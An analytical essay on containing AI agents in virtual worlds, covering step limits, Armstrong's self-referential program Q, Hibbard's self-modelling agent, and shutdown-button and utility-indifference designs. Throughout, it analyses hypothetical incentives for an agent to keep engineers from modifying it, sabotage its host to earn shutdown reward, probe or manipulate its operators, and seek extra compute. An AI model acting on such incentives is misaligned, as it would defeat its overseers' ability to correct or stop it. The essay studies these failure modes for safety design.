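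Hutter's AIXI has no resource limits. His variant AIXItl is an attempt to make it computable by adding a time limit t and a length limit l. AIXItl considers programs of at most l bits, each of which proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. It searches through proofs up to some fixed length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their reward. In each cycle of observation and action, it runs each of these programs for at most t steps and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate.

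Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well, in a sense he defined, as any program within the two limits that has a proof of this kind. The result doesn't cover a good program that lacks a short enough proof. It also concerns expected reward over all the computable worlds that AIXI considers, so it is weak evidence about performance in a particular lock world. A commenter under *I dream of AIXI*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that even the original AIXI is "optimal" only in the sense that no other program does better in one possible world without doing worse in another.

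AIXItl also exceeds its own time limit. There are about 2^l programs of length l, so a cycle can take about t·2^l steps, in addition to the initial search for proofs. With t = 10,000 and l = 100, this is roughly 10^34 steps. A computer running a billion steps per second would need about 4 × 10^17 years for one cycle. The limits apply to the programs AIXItl chooses among, much as Armstrong's first limits applied to a subagent, but AIXItl itself needs far more computing power. It is therefore not an agent whose specification contains its own limits. A virtual agent has to do all its searching, including any search for proofs, within its own steps.

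### Agents that are part of their world's dynamics

AIXI's memory is also unlike that of any physical machine. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, emphasise that in the real world an agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. They show that in certain environments only truly random behaviour is optimal. A simple case suggests how this could happen. If the environment erases an agent's memory before every move and always shows it the same observation, a deterministic agent makes the same move each time, while an agent that chooses at random can vary its moves. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, argue that no earlier theory of universal intelligence was practical, because none accounted for real-world constraints.

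A designer of a virtual world can choose how much of the agent the world can affect. Armstrong's extension is separate from the room, so the room can affect the agent's memory only through the defined channels. The designer can instead make the agent out of the same material as everything else in its world, under the same laws. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical account of such agents.

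Lewandowski and colleagues study continual learning, in which a system never stops adapting. According to the big world hypothesis, the world is bigger than the agent. An agent in such a world may be unable to learn a fixed best solution and should keep updating an approximate one. Earlier researchers represented this by limiting an agent's memory, computation or energy. Lewandowski and colleagues consider such limits ad hoc and hard to incorporate, and think they may reduce the benefit of giving an agent more capacity. They wanted the limits to follow from the agent's place in the world.

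Lewandowski and colleagues define a world as countably many places, each holding a symbol from a finite set, with only finitely many places non-blank. A transition function T turns the world's state into the next state. They require the world to be universal, meaning that it can simulate any algorithm, and uniformly local, meaning that every place follows the same rule and depends only on a finite neighbourhood. Conway's Game of Life is an example. It is an infinite grid of black or white cells, and each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. People have built a universal Turing machine in it. Lewandowski and colleagues use it only to show that such worlds exist, and don't suggest programming an agent there.

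An embedded agent is an automaton in a finite region of this world. It has input cells X, output cells Y and internal cells Θ. Its rule π determines the output from the input and the internal state, and its rule u updates the internal state. Over k steps of world time, only some surrounding set of cells can influence Θ. If this set is exactly X, the agent's next internal state depends only on its present internal state and its input. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that such an agent is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partially observed environment. The Cartesian boundary therefore holds exactly for this agent, even though the agent is made of cells of that world.

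The resource limits also follow from the rules. A finite region has finitely many states, so the agent can't produce some sequences of inputs and outputs. The agent has a minimum size, because building any automaton takes some number of cells. It may also be slower than its world, since the world may need several ticks to carry out one of the agent's steps. Armstrong's designer chooses the number of steps per tick, while in a world like Life that number depends on the agent's construction. If the world's laws allow it, such an agent might also build more memory out of neighbouring cells. Armstrong's extension therefore seems better for keeping the limits fixed.

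Lewandowski and colleagues then define a goal for the agent, called interactivity. The algorithmic complexity K(b) of a string b is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Interactivity is K(future) − K(future | past), where "past" and "future" refer to the agent's inputs and outputs, and the bar means that the program may use the past as data. Interactivity is close to zero for an agent that outputs only zeros, because its future is simple even without the past, and for random noise, because the past doesn't help to predict it. A high score requires a complicated future that the past makes predictable. The maximum score grows with the agent's capacity, and Lewandowski and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on it that depend on capacity.

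Nobody can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so the experiments used prediction errors instead. The agent's policy produced actions of 1,000 numbers each, and another part of the agent learned to predict them. The policy planned about ten actions ahead. It learned to maximize the difference between the errors of a predictor frozen at the start of the plan and those of a copy that kept learning along the way. It did well by choosing actions that were hard to predict at first but possible to learn.

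Neural networks with only linear layers sustained their interactivity, and their actions looked like a slowly changing wave. Making these networks deeper raised interactivity a lot, and making them wider raised it slightly. Networks with ReLUs, a common nonlinear element, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern. The networks had at most four layers. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that instability in their training method might explain part of the difference.

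The networks in the experiments ran on ordinary hardware with no environment, and their only input was their own previous actions, so the experiments don't test an agent built inside a virtual world. They are evidence about learning systems that pursue interactivity. The argument for exact resource limits rests on the definitions and proofs.

These results also show that resource limits can be exact even if the agent has no reason to keep them. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that an agent that seeks interactivity can always use more capacity to get a higher score. The agent in the lock world would also benefit from more steps, but only up to 12,750, which would let it test 255 strings and open any lock.

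## Making extra computing power worthless to the agent

An agent that would benefit from more computing power has a reason to seek it. Hibbard's chess machine, for example, might dismantle infrastructure and human bodies to get material for larger circuits. In September 2015, Armstrong tried to remove this incentive by changing what the agent looks for. A string would count as a result only if it did well in the virtual world and was one the agent would return when running exactly as specified.

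### The program Q

Armstrong expresses this condition as a statement, r(P, O, V, T), about a program P, a string O, a virtual world V and a utility threshold T. The statement has two parts, and both must be true:

- P returns O when it runs on V.
- Either E(u|O) > T, or O is the empty string ∅.

E(u|O) is the expected utility of the virtual world when its input is O. The program Q(V, P, T) looks for a non-empty string O that makes r(P, O, V, T) true. It returns that string if it finds one and ∅ otherwise.

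So far P could be any program. Armstrong proposes giving Q its own specification in place of P, which he writes as Q(V, Q, T). Kleene's recursion theorem makes this possible. From here on, Q means this finished program, including its machine, memory and step limit. It searches for a string that has high enough utility and that Q itself returns.

Armstrong's definition specifies only what counts as a result. He doesn't say how Q should find good strings or calculate expected utility, and jokingly leaves that to the superintelligence.

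He uses a threshold to avoid the complications of maximising, but he doesn't list them. One is that showing that a string is the best possible requires ruling out every alternative, while showing that it exceeds T takes only a calculation about that string. Another comes from the first part of r. Q returns exactly one string, so that string is automatically the best of the strings Q returns, however bad it is. A fixed threshold doesn't depend on what Q returns.

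The threshold also means that Q gains nothing by searching further once it has a good enough string. But until then, extra steps would still improve its chances, and a higher threshold is likely to make the search longer. So the first part of r has to make extra computing power worthless.

### Q in the lock world

In this example, Q tests the lock world's strings in order from 0 to 255, with T = 0.5. The lock is deterministic, so E(u|O) is 1 for the winning string and 0 for all others. At 50 steps per test, Q's 10,000 steps are enough to test strings 0 to 199, assuming for now that Q needs no steps to reason about itself.

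If the winning string is 150, Q finds it on the 151st test, after 7,550 steps, and returns it. Both parts of r are true.

If the winning string is 230, all 200 tests fail and Q returns ∅. The agent described earlier would have guessed one of the 56 untested strings, but Q can't show that any of them exceeds the threshold. Q therefore opens 200 of the 256 possible locks, compared with an average of 201 for the guessing agent.

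Suppose the winning string is still 230, but the operators let the same code run for 20,000 steps. After 11,550 steps it finds that 230 opens the lock, so the second part of r(Q, 230, V, T) is true. But the first part is false, because Q as specified has only 10,000 steps and returns ∅. If the longer run applies the rule correctly, it also returns ∅, even though it has the combination in memory.

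This works only if "Q" keeps referring to the original specification. If the program instead got its description by inspecting the machine it was running on, then on the longer run it would find a limit of 20,000 steps and describe a different program, which does return 230. Both parts of r would be true of that program, and the extra steps would be useful. The step limit must therefore be part of the data from which the program reconstructs its own specification. The code must also check the first part of r, since an ordinary search that stops at the first success would return 230.

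The argument also works only if E(u|O) is an exact fact about the virtual world. If it were the agent's current estimate, and T were 0.01, then after 157 failures each of the 99 remaining strings would have a 1/99 chance of success, just above the threshold. Q could then return any of them, even though it had enough steps left for 43 more tests. Its overall success rate would fall to 158/256, about 62%. Whether r was true would also depend on how far the calculation had got, so extra computing power could change the answer.

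Armstrong also wanted Q to have no interest in offers to modify its virtual world. This is easier to achieve because r refers to the unmodified world. Q would gain nothing from the modification, just as an agent with a goal about an abstract game gains nothing by overwriting the board.

### Can Q prove what it will return?

Suppose Q has found that string 150 opens the lock. Before returning 150, Q must also establish that it will return 150, which is circular. The definition of r allows two outcomes. If Q returns 150, then r(Q, 150, V, T) is true and the output is correct. If Q returns ∅, then r(Q, 150, V, T) is false, so there was nothing to find and ∅ is also correct. Q can therefore always return nothing and still satisfy the definition, unless the designer says more about what it means to "find" a string.

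The sentence "This sentence is true" has a similar problem, because it can consistently be called either true or false. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a formal sentence asserting its own provability is provable, and therefore true. His theorem applies to any formal system F that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and for reasoning about its own proofs. If F can prove "if F proves A, then A", then F can prove A.

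To apply the theorem, suppose finding a string means finding a proof in F. Q tests strings until one passes, then looks for a proof of r for that string alone. Let A be the statement r(Q, 150, V, T).

1. F can check the calculation showing that 150 is the first string to pass, so F proves the second part of A.
2. F can also follow Q's code, which returns 150 if the search finds a proof of A.
3. F therefore proves "if F proves A, then A".
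4. By Löb's theorem, F proves A.

If its search has no limit, Q eventually finds this proof and returns 150, even though returning ∅ would have been consistent with the definition of r.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses the same trick as a quine to construct a sentence B that is equivalent in F to "if F proves B, then A". If F proves B, it can check that proof, so it also proves that F proves B. Combining this with B gives a proof of A, and A then follows by the theorem's assumption. F can carry out all this reasoning itself, so it proves "if F proves B, then A". That is equivalent to B, so F proves B. F can then also prove that it has proved B, and together these give A.

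The theorem is not enough when the search is bounded, because it guarantees that a proof exists but gives no limit on its length. After finding string 150, Q has 2,450 steps left. If finding the proof takes 3,000 steps, Q runs out and returns ∅, which makes A false.

Q therefore needs a version of the theorem that accounts for the limit. Andrew Critch proved one in 2016. Roughly, it guarantees that a short enough proof exists if the search limit is large enough. The limit required may be far beyond what a small machine can search. If Q tried possible proofs blindly, one per step, it couldn't try every string of 13 bits or fewer in 10,000 steps, and a useful proof would be much longer. A designer could work out the proof in advance and store it in Q, which would then only have to check it. The proof would have to be about the finished program, with the stored proof included.

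Armstrong suggests an approach that may avoid the need for Löb's theorem, which he doesn't mention. He would have Q first prove roughly "if Q proves that E(u|O) > T, then r(Q, O, V, T)". This is easy to prove if Q's code returns any string it has proved good enough. Q then acts on a proof about utility rather than a proof about its own output, so the reasoning is no longer circular.

But the code then no longer checks the first part of r, so a longer run might return 230. The designer can prevent this by limiting the statement to what Q proves within its first 10,000 steps and having the code count its steps. The longer run doesn't find string 230 until step 11,550, so the statement doesn't apply and the program returns ∅. This seems the more practical way to build Q for the lock world, although the program is then little more than a search with a step counter and a proof that the counter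 works.

A program that always returns ∅ also causes a problem for testers. The clause about ∅ makes r true of this program even if it never does any work, so a tester who checked only r would approve it. The tester should also check that the program opens locks.

### Small offers, large offers and the withdrawal

To Armstrong, his construction seemed to make Q reject small offers of extra resources and be indifferent to large ones. He doesn't explain the difference in detail, but notes that a program with more resources is no longer Q. Such a program can't assume that Q proves whatever it proves, so it would have to work out what Q returns in some other way.

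The lock world suggests why the size of the offer might matter. Suppose the winning string is 150 and simulating one of Q's steps takes ten steps. A program with 20,000 steps could simulate at most 2,000 of Q's steps, or 40 tests. It would find that 150 opens the lock but couldn't confirm by simulation that Q returns 150, so it would return ∅, which is a worse result than with no offer. A program with 200,000 steps could simulate Q's whole run, confirm that Q returns 150, and return the same string, so the large offer wouldn't change the result.

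On this reading, Q rejects small offers only because the enlarged program reasons badly about Q. A better reasoner with 20,000 steps could prove from Q's code, without simulating any tests, that Q returns the first success among its first 200 tests. It would then be indifferent to small offers as well. Indifference is also safer than rejection, because an agent that rejects an offer prefers one state of its host to another.

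Armstrong withdrew the idea in March 2016 because of a preference of this kind. In the withdrawn version, the agent looks for the action with the highest expected utility that a particular machine, A, could compute. The designer tells the agent that it is machine A, so the agent can assume that A can compute whatever the agent computes. This assumption would no longer hold if the agent modified itself, so it wouldn't modify itself. Armstrong had hoped that such an agent could know about the real world and keep working when the real world interfered, without using that knowledge in its calculations.

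Armstrong concluded that the idea doesn't work in that form. If an agent has reason not to modify itself, it also has reason to prevent others from modifying it. It therefore has preferences about the real world, and might devote an isolated subsystem to manipulating that world. Armstrong kept the idea on record in case someone could use part of it.

The lock world can also show how strong this incentive might be. Suppose the agent has tested 100 strings without success and has 5,000 steps left, enough to test 100 of the remaining 156 strings. It then has a 64% chance of finding the combination. An engineer is about to add memory to the computer, after which the agent could no longer vouch for its results and would return ∅. If the agent cares whether this run succeeds, keeping the engineer away raises its expected utility by 0.64. Separating its knowledge of the real world from its search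 doesn't remove this incentive, because it can use that knowledge against the engineer without using it to choose a string.

Armstrong's objection seems decisive against an agent whose goal concerns the machine it is running on. Such an agent believes it is machine A, which is a physical process that an engineer can change. The objection is weaker if the goal concerns Q as a mathematical object. An engineer who adds memory is then running a different program, but this doesn't change what Q returns, so Q's result needs no protection. Q's only output is also O, so it can resist an engineer only if its search process can act on the host in some other way.

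### Agents designed to value extra resources

In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard (2015) wanted an agent to recognise the value of more computing power. The paper starts from an ideal agent much like AIXI, which a real agent can only approximate because the full calculation can require impossibly large resources. The real agent ought to be able to predict that a better approximation would bring it more utility, but it lacks the resources to find out how much by doing the larger calculation. Simulating that calculation slowly doesn't help either, because the environment keeps changing in the meantime.

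Hibbard's solution is for the agent to learn from its own record. After each interaction it looks back and calculates how well things went from each earlier time step i up to the present step t:

value(i) = [u(i) + γ·u(i+1) + … + γ^(t−i)·u(t)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1))

Here u(i) is the utility at step i, between 0 and 1, and γ is the discount factor. The division puts short and long stretches of history on the same scale. With γ = 0.9, three steps with utilities 0, 1 and 1 have a discounted sum of 1.71, and dividing by 0.271 gives about 6.3. Three steps with utility 1 would give 10, as would an endless series of such steps.

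The agent adds these values to its record as if they were observations. It then looks for the program that best explains the whole record, favouring shorter programs. Because the record includes the agent's own past values, this program models both the environment and the agent. The agent uses it to predict the value that would follow each possible next action, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. It doesn't plan any further ahead, so it doesn't need to assume anything about what form it will have later.

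The self-modelling agent can value resources it doesn't yet have because it learns how its resources relate to its future utility. Hibbard compares this to chess, where Ferreira found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a program searches and how well it plays. A programmer can use that relationship to predict how strong an improved program will be before building it. The agent can also learn from other agents, because one short explanation that covers its own improvements and theirs is more probable than two separate ones.

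Suppose such an agent opens many locks and can buy more steps. With 5,000 steps, the best strategy opens about 39% of locks, and with 10,000 it opens about 79%. An agent with experience of both would learn that buying steps is worthwhile. Q and Hibbard's agent both rely on self-models, but Q's is an exact specification that determines which results count, while Hibbard's is a learned estimate of how results would change if the agent itself changed.

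Leaving the purchase of extra computing steps off the list of actions isn't enough if the agent can get them another way. Hibbard describes a similar problem with an agent that judges actions by human values. In one design he considers, the agent's definition replaces those values with more recent ones as time passes, but the agent chooses each action as though the values of a single date applied throughout. It may then choose to remove the updates from its definition. An agent may likewise remove a step limit that appears only in its definition, because its utility would be higher without the limit. Armstrong's construction puts the limit into the test for success, so removing it from the running program produces no better result.

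Hibbard warns that an AI's interest in resources could lead it to harm people who have resources it can use, but he doesn't try to remove that interest. He relies on the agent learning human values accurately, and adds a safeguard against changing people so that they are easier to please. The agent compares two ratings of the events that follow an action, one from people as they were before the action and one from people as they are afterward. In the strictest version, the action gets a value of zero if people at any later time would rate those events higher than people did before the action.

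He finds it hard to imagine a proof that an agent trained in this way will avoid such actions, but thinks it may be possible to estimate the probability that it will. He expects practical AI systems to depend on statistical learning, so safety may have to rest on statistical confidence rather than logical proof. If he is right, that is a problem for Q, whose indifference to extra resources depends on exact reasoning about its own code. A system that learned from its own performance might discover that extra steps help, as Hibbard's agent is meant to.

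### Mennen's reply about abstract hardware

In an exchange about Mennen's post of 31 July 2018 on AIs that optimise toy worlds (LessWrong, 2018), Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, said he didn't see why an AI with a goal about an abstract computation would not want more computing power. It could use the power for its own thinking, leave the abstract computation as it was, and probably do better. To avoid this, Shah argued, the AI would have to want the result of running itself on the virtual world without modification or extra computing power, which he thought would be very hard to achieve.

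Shah's condition is close to the first part of Armstrong's r. Mennen instead treats the AI and its toy world as a single abstract computation, and his answer doesn't use a program that reasons about its own output. People merely watch the computation by simulating it. If the AI manipulated them into running a similar AI with more computing power, it would increase its influence over their simulation of the toy world, but not over the abstract world it was trying to optimise.

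Shah replied that this seemed fatalistic and hard to reconcile with an agent that has preferences. Mennen then described a small world that exists only as a mathematical structure, with physics much like the real world's. It contains an AI on idealised hardware that is trying to give the rest of that world some desired property. The structure contains no human spectators and no spare computers to seize. Trying to influence spectators would waste the AI's limited computing power, so if the AI considered such a plan at all, it would discard it. An accurate simulation of the AI would therefore behave the same way. Shah said this made the idea clearer, but he wasn't sure which of his beliefs had changed.

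The charge of fatalism seems to fail. The code and starting state of any deterministic program, including an ordinary chess program, fix its output in advance. The chess program still has to compare moves to produce that output, and it has preferences in the sense that it chooses moves that score higher.

The lock world can illustrate Mennen's main point. Suppose the guessing agent spends 500 of its 10,000 steps writing a message in its memory, where the operators might read it, to ask for more steps. This leaves time for ten fewer tests and lowers its chance of success from 201/256 (about 79%) to 191/256 (about 75%). If the operators agree, they start a program with 20,000 steps, and that program opens the lock. But the agent with 10,000 steps is a different mathematical object whose chance is still 75%, so asking was a mistake if its goal concerns only its own abstract world.

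Mennen assumes, however, that the program people run really has this goal. An accurate simulation behaves like the abstract program it simulates, even if that program produces a message meant to manipulate its operators. Nobody in the abstract world can read the message, but an accurate run would reproduce it in the real world, where people could. Mennen's AI is harmless because it chooses its actions by their effects in the abstract world, and simulating it accurately only preserves this property.

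He also assumes that the whole AI is inside that world, since limits on a subagent don't limit a planner outside it.

Mennen therefore seems right about the agent he describes, and he shows that its goal and its limits can be compatible without the self-reference in Q. Shah's doubt about whether anyone could build such an agent remains, because Mennen's argument starts with a program that already has the right goal. The argument also applies only while the simulation is accurate, and a memory error or an engineer can change the program while it runs.

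## Deciding what the agent does when the real world interferes

Faults and engineers can change a running program, so the designer has to decide how the agent treats a break, an event that the virtual world's rules do not allow. The agent can assume breaks are impossible, lose utility when one happens, or shut itself down. The choice also affects how the agent behaves before a break, because an agent that can foresee one may try to prevent or cause it, and either aim would be a goal about the host.

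The designer's chosen response to a fault works only if the fault leaves intact the code that carries it out. If the fault corrupts the part of the program that selects actions, the design no longer determines what the agent does.

### Holding a break to be impossible

The designer can give the agent the rules of its world as certain truths. After a fault, such an agent carries on as if nothing had happened. Suppose Q has tested strings 0 to 119 in the lock world, and an eight-bit counter holds 120, the next string to test. A fault flips the counter's leading bit, so it now reads 248. Q tests the last eight strings, finds nothing and returns ∅, having skipped the winning string, 150.

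An agent that learns from its observations could do worse. If a fault deletes the tumour from the record of Armstrong's room, the agent has to explain this by events inside the room, perhaps by the last drug it gave. The operators might then copy a useless treatment. If no history that the rules allow fits the observation, the agent can't update its beliefs at all, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating, involves dividing by the probability the agent gave the observation, which is zero. The agent's behaviour then depends on details of the code.

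Before a fault, this agent has no reason to protect or damage the host, since an event with probability zero adds nothing to expected utility. Armstrong got a similar result in September 2015 by defining Q's utility over the unmodified virtual world. The drawback is that the operators get no warning when a run has gone wrong.

### Penalising a break

Suppose instead that u lies between 0 and 1 and the agent loses 10 for every fault. Once a fault has happened, nothing can recover the loss, so the agent continues with the damaged run. If the penalty depends on a log of faults, the agent would also benefit from deleting the entry.

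The agent's incentive before any interference happens is more worrying. If an engineer is about to replace a memory module, and this has a 5% chance of flipping a bit, the expected penalty is 0.5. Keeping the engineer away is then worth as much to the agent as raising its chance of opening the lock from 30% to 80%. The penalty therefore gives the agent a strong preference about the real world, which the virtual world was meant to prevent.

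A designer could penalise only the breaks that the agent causes, but would need a reliable test of what it caused. In *The germ of an idea*, Armstrong discusses a similar problem with an AI that loses utility for having too much impact on the world. The AI might aim for a harmful outcome that carries only a small penalty. He suggests having the AI estimate its impact as if the penalty didn't exist, so that it wouldn't plan around the penalty.

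### Shutting down after a break

Most goals give an agent a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't pursue them afterwards. In a paper hosted by MIRI, Armstrong, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They analyse utility functions meant to make an agent shut down safely when someone presses a button, whereas in Armstrong's design of March 2016 the agent presses the button itself.

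The agent in *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds* considers two hypotheses about its model of the virtual machine:

- H1: the model is entirely correct.
- H2: random bits in the virtual world sometimes flip.

A flipped bit is impossible under H1, so an agent that clearly sees one becomes certain of H2. To the operators, a flip means the host isn't running the program correctly. The agent also treats any new ability its model can't explain as evidence for H2. If an engineer gives it extra memory, it should become suspicious and stop, whereas Q would be indifferent.

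Pressing the shutdown button B sends the operators a signal and ends the virtual world, including the agent. Let T_B be the time step at which the agent presses B, r a discount factor slightly below 1, and u a utility function between 0 and 1. The agent tries to maximise

u* = r^(T_B) · ((u|H1) + (2|H2))

The natural reading is that a history is worth r^(T_B)·u if H1 is true and r^(T_B)·2 if H2 is true. If the agent gives H2 probability p, the expected value is r^(T_B)·[(1 − p)u + 2p]. Under H1 the agent benefits from doing its task well, but under H2 it benefits only from pressing B sooner. An agent that never presses B has an infinite T_B and gets nothing, so even under H1 it should press B when it finishes its task.

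### How suspicious the agent has to be

Suppose r is 0.999 and the agent can press B now with u = 0.2, or work for 300 more steps and press it with u = 0.9. No new evidence about H2 will arrive in the meantime. Since 0.999^300 is about 0.741, the two options are worth:

- pressing now: 0.2(1 − p) + 2p = 0.2 + 1.8p
- waiting: 0.741 × [0.9(1 − p) + 2p] ≈ 0.667 + 0.815p

Pressing now is better if 0.985p > 0.467, or p is above about 0.47. An agent that sees a 40% chance that its world is corrupt would therefore still work for another 300 steps.

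The same algebra gives a general rule. If u₁ is the utility now, u₂ the utility after n more steps, and d = r^n, the agent presses at once when

p > g / (g + 2(1 − d)), where g = d·u₂ − u₁

Here g is what the agent gains by waiting if H1 is true, and 2(1 − d) is what it loses by waiting if H2 is true. The threshold depends heavily on r:

| r | Value of d after 300 steps | Agent presses B at once if p exceeds |
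|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0 (it always presses) |
| 0.998 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 0.9999 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

Armstrong remarked that the definition of u* could probably be improved and that it might involve unfortunate trade-offs. The table shows one such trade-off: with a low r, the agent abandons a worthwhile task even if it is sure that nothing is wrong, while with a high r, it finishes the task even if it is fairly sure that something is. As r approaches 1, the threshold for stopping approaches certainty, because the reward of 2 will be almost undiminished when the work is done. An agent with evidence clear enough to make it certain of H2 still presses B immediately for any r below 1.

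The agent is even less willing to press if it can gather new evidence first. Suppose that in one step it could run a test that settles whether H2 is true. At p = 0.5, pressing now is worth 1.1, but testing first is worth about 1.33. The agent would press without testing only if p were above about 0.996. A test that recalculates part of the agent's memory uses only one step, but the agent has the same reason to run tests that affect people outside.

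In *AIs in virtual worlds discounted mixed utility reward*, Armstrong proposed a replacement with thresholds that hold whatever evidence arrives. W is the virtual world as specified, and W′ is the same world with possible random interference. The agent earns a reward r_t between a and 1 on each turn, where a is a positive number below 1, and an additional R′ if it shuts down in W′. If it shuts down on turn T, its total is

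γ^T·I·R′ + Σ γ^t·r_t, with the sum running from t = 0 to T − 1

where γ is the discount factor and I is 1 in W′ and 0 in W. Let f(x) = (1 − x)/x, which is the odds against something with probability x. Armstrong proves that if f(p)/f(q) < 1 − γ, the designer can choose a and R′ so that the agent always shuts down when its probability for W′ is above p, and never does so while it is below q.

The proof compares shutting down with the best and worst cases of carrying on. If the probability is p, then in the best case the agent learns the truth on the next turn, and either earns the maximum reward forever in W or collects R′ one turn late in W′. Immediate shutdown is still better if R′ > f(p)/(1 − γ)². If the probability is q, then in the worst case the agent learns nothing more and earns the minimum reward forever. Carrying on is still better if R′ < a·f(q)/(1 − γ). Some R′ and a satisfy both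 bounds whenever the theorem's condition holds. The proof leaves out the ordinary rewards the agent would earn in W′, but including them leads to the same condition.

With γ = 0.9, a designer who wants the agent to shut down when the probability is above 50% can guarantee that it keeps working only when the probability is below about 9%. With γ = 0.999, that limit falls to 0.1%. A corollary narrows the gap between the two bounds by requiring the probability to stay above the upper bound or below the lower one for n turns. It applies if the agent can shut down only on every nth turn. With n = 300 and γ = 0.999, the lower bound rises to about 20%.

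### Whether the payment rewards sabotage

The original formula gives a value of 2 under H2, although u is never more than 1. Suppose the agent knows that heavy calculation strains the host and that ten steps of it will flip a bit. Pressing B after the flip would be worth 0.999^10 × 2, or about 1.98. If the agent is otherwise confident of H1, doing the task properly is worth only 0.67. It would therefore break its own machine, and even a 1% chance of success would justify the ten steps.

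The replacement makes this incentive much stronger. With γ = 0.9 and a shutdown threshold of 50%, R′ has to be above 100, while an agent earning the maximum reward forever would get only 10. With γ = 0.999, R′ has to be more than a thousand times what the agent could earn by working.

This incentive depends on the agent thinking that it can affect whether H2 is true. If the agent thinks it can only discover whether H2 is true, it cannot expect any experiment to raise H2's probability. A result may raise or lower that probability, but the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each result is, equals the probability the agent started with.

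Armstrong considered strained hardware in *The alternate hypothesis for AIs in virtual worlds*, a follow-up about how to define H2. He expected real faults to be biased, with bits flipping more often in one corner of the virtual world than elsewhere. If the evidence were unclear, an agent that allows each bit its own unknown flip rate would recognise such a pattern faster than one that assumes a single unknown rate for all bits. He concluded that H2 should include almost every structured process that could flip bits at random.

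But Armstrong excluded flips that the agent's own actions cause, even though he recognised that its actions might cause some. He did so because an agent that considered this possibility might form theories about the people outside and test them, for instance by creating something seductive in its world to see whether anyone interferes. He also excluded flips by complex AIs, to prevent acausal dealings with them. These exclusions remove the incentive for sabotage too, but they make safety depend partly on the agent's ignorance, a dependence his proposal otherwise avoids.

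The agent would have little chance to learn the truth from experience. It shuts down after the first unmistakable flip, and if the operators then erase its memory, it never sees a pattern. It could still work out from what it knows about computers that heavy use causes faults. Armstrong thought builders could test a definition of H2 before running a powerful AI. They could certainly flip bits on purpose and measure how quickly a weak agent stops, but that test wouldn't show whether a more capable agent would think of the hypothesis they had excluded.

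*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) examines a more extreme design, in which the AI's primary goal is to be shut down and useful work is secondary. The AI works in a weak inner sandbox, and the off switch is just outside it, within a much stronger outer one. An AI with dangerous abilities should be able to escape the inner sandbox and switch itself off. Conitzer warns that it might instead create other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off, or delay while it changes the world to suit its plan. Armstrong's agent doesn't need such plans to press its button, because it can always reach it, but it may lack a break that makes pressing worthwhile. Conitzer also warns that the safeguard becomes pointless if operators respond to each shutdown by making the next one harder, and this applies to both designs.

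### Making the agent indifferent

A smaller reward under H2 would remove the reason for sabotage. If the reward were 0.2 instead of 2, causing a flip would be worth less than 0.2, compared with 0.67 for doing the task. But a break would then leave the agent worse off, so it would have a reason to protect the host, and in the earlier example it wouldn't press B until p was above about 0.9. To remove both incentives, the reward has to equal what the agent would have expected without the break.

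Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, shows how to make such a correction. His example is an AI that people have surrounded with explosives. It would normally try to take control of the detonator, but it would have no reason to do so if it valued being blown up as much as carrying on. Let X be a chance event with outcome 1 or 0, such as a quantum measurement that sets off the explosives if it comes out 1. Let E be a set of possible worlds with the same history up to X, divided into E₁, where X comes out 1, and E₀, where it comes out 0. U(E₁) and U(E₀) are the average utilities of these two groups, weighted by probability. The corrected utility of a world ω is

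- v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀) if X comes out 1
- v(ω) = u(ω) otherwise

The average of v over E₁ is U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which equals U(E₀). The agent therefore expects the same utility from either outcome, and Armstrong proves that its decisions before X don't depend on how likely each outcome is. If X is a bit flip that would lower the average utility from 0.7 to 0.1, the correction adds 0.6 to every world in which the flip happens.

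The designer has to calculate the correction separately for each history. Suppose two histories are equally likely. Without a flip, the first leads to utility 2 and the second to 0, and with a flip both lead to 0. Adding 1 to the utility of every world with a flip makes the overall averages equal. But if the agent then learns that it is in the first history, it expects 2 without a flip and 1 with a flip, so it is no longer indifferent. The right corrections are 2 for the first history and 0 for the second. In 2010, Armstrong doubted that people could sort the possible histories of the real world in this way. Sorting them should be easier in a virtual world, where each history is a list of exact states.

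This correction doesn't make the agent stop after a break. Adding the same amount to every world in E₁ leaves their order unchanged, so the agent goes on pursuing u in the damaged world. *Indifference utility functions* gives a formula for an AI whose goal people may change by pressing a button. With w as the new utility function, the AI's overall utility is

(1 − I)·u + I·(w + C)

where I is 1 if someone presses the button and the change succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The compensation C does the same job as the extra reward in Holtman's terminal agent. It is the expected value of u if someone presses the button but the change fails, minus the expected value of w if it succeeds.

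A designer could adapt this to breaks by having a break trigger the change and comparing what the agent expects with and without one. Suppose w is 1 if the agent shuts down promptly after a break and less if it delays. If the agent expected 0.7 from its task, C is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. A break followed by prompt shutdown is then worth 0.7, the same as no break, while delay is worth less. The agent therefore has no reason to cause or prevent a break, but it still has a reason to shut down promptly after one.

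Real faults fit the mathematics less well than quantum measurements do. Armstrong preferred a quantum event because its probability stays fixed. If the agent learned beforehand that X was certain to be 1, the correction would require the average utility of a group of impossible worlds, so the calculation would divide zero by zero. An agent might predict an engineer's visit with the same certainty. Armstrong also warned that a self-modifying AI might undermine its indifference, for example by changing how it values worlds in which X never takes place. An agent that is indifferent to whether a break happens would still benefit from detecting one early, so it might still test the outside world.

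In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train agents to pursue their goals effectively for any given length of run, but to choose randomly between lengths. This avoids calculating compensation. Simple agents moving around small grids learned to do both. Such an agent might not care whether a fault cut its run short, but that wouldn't make it shut down when it noticed a fault.

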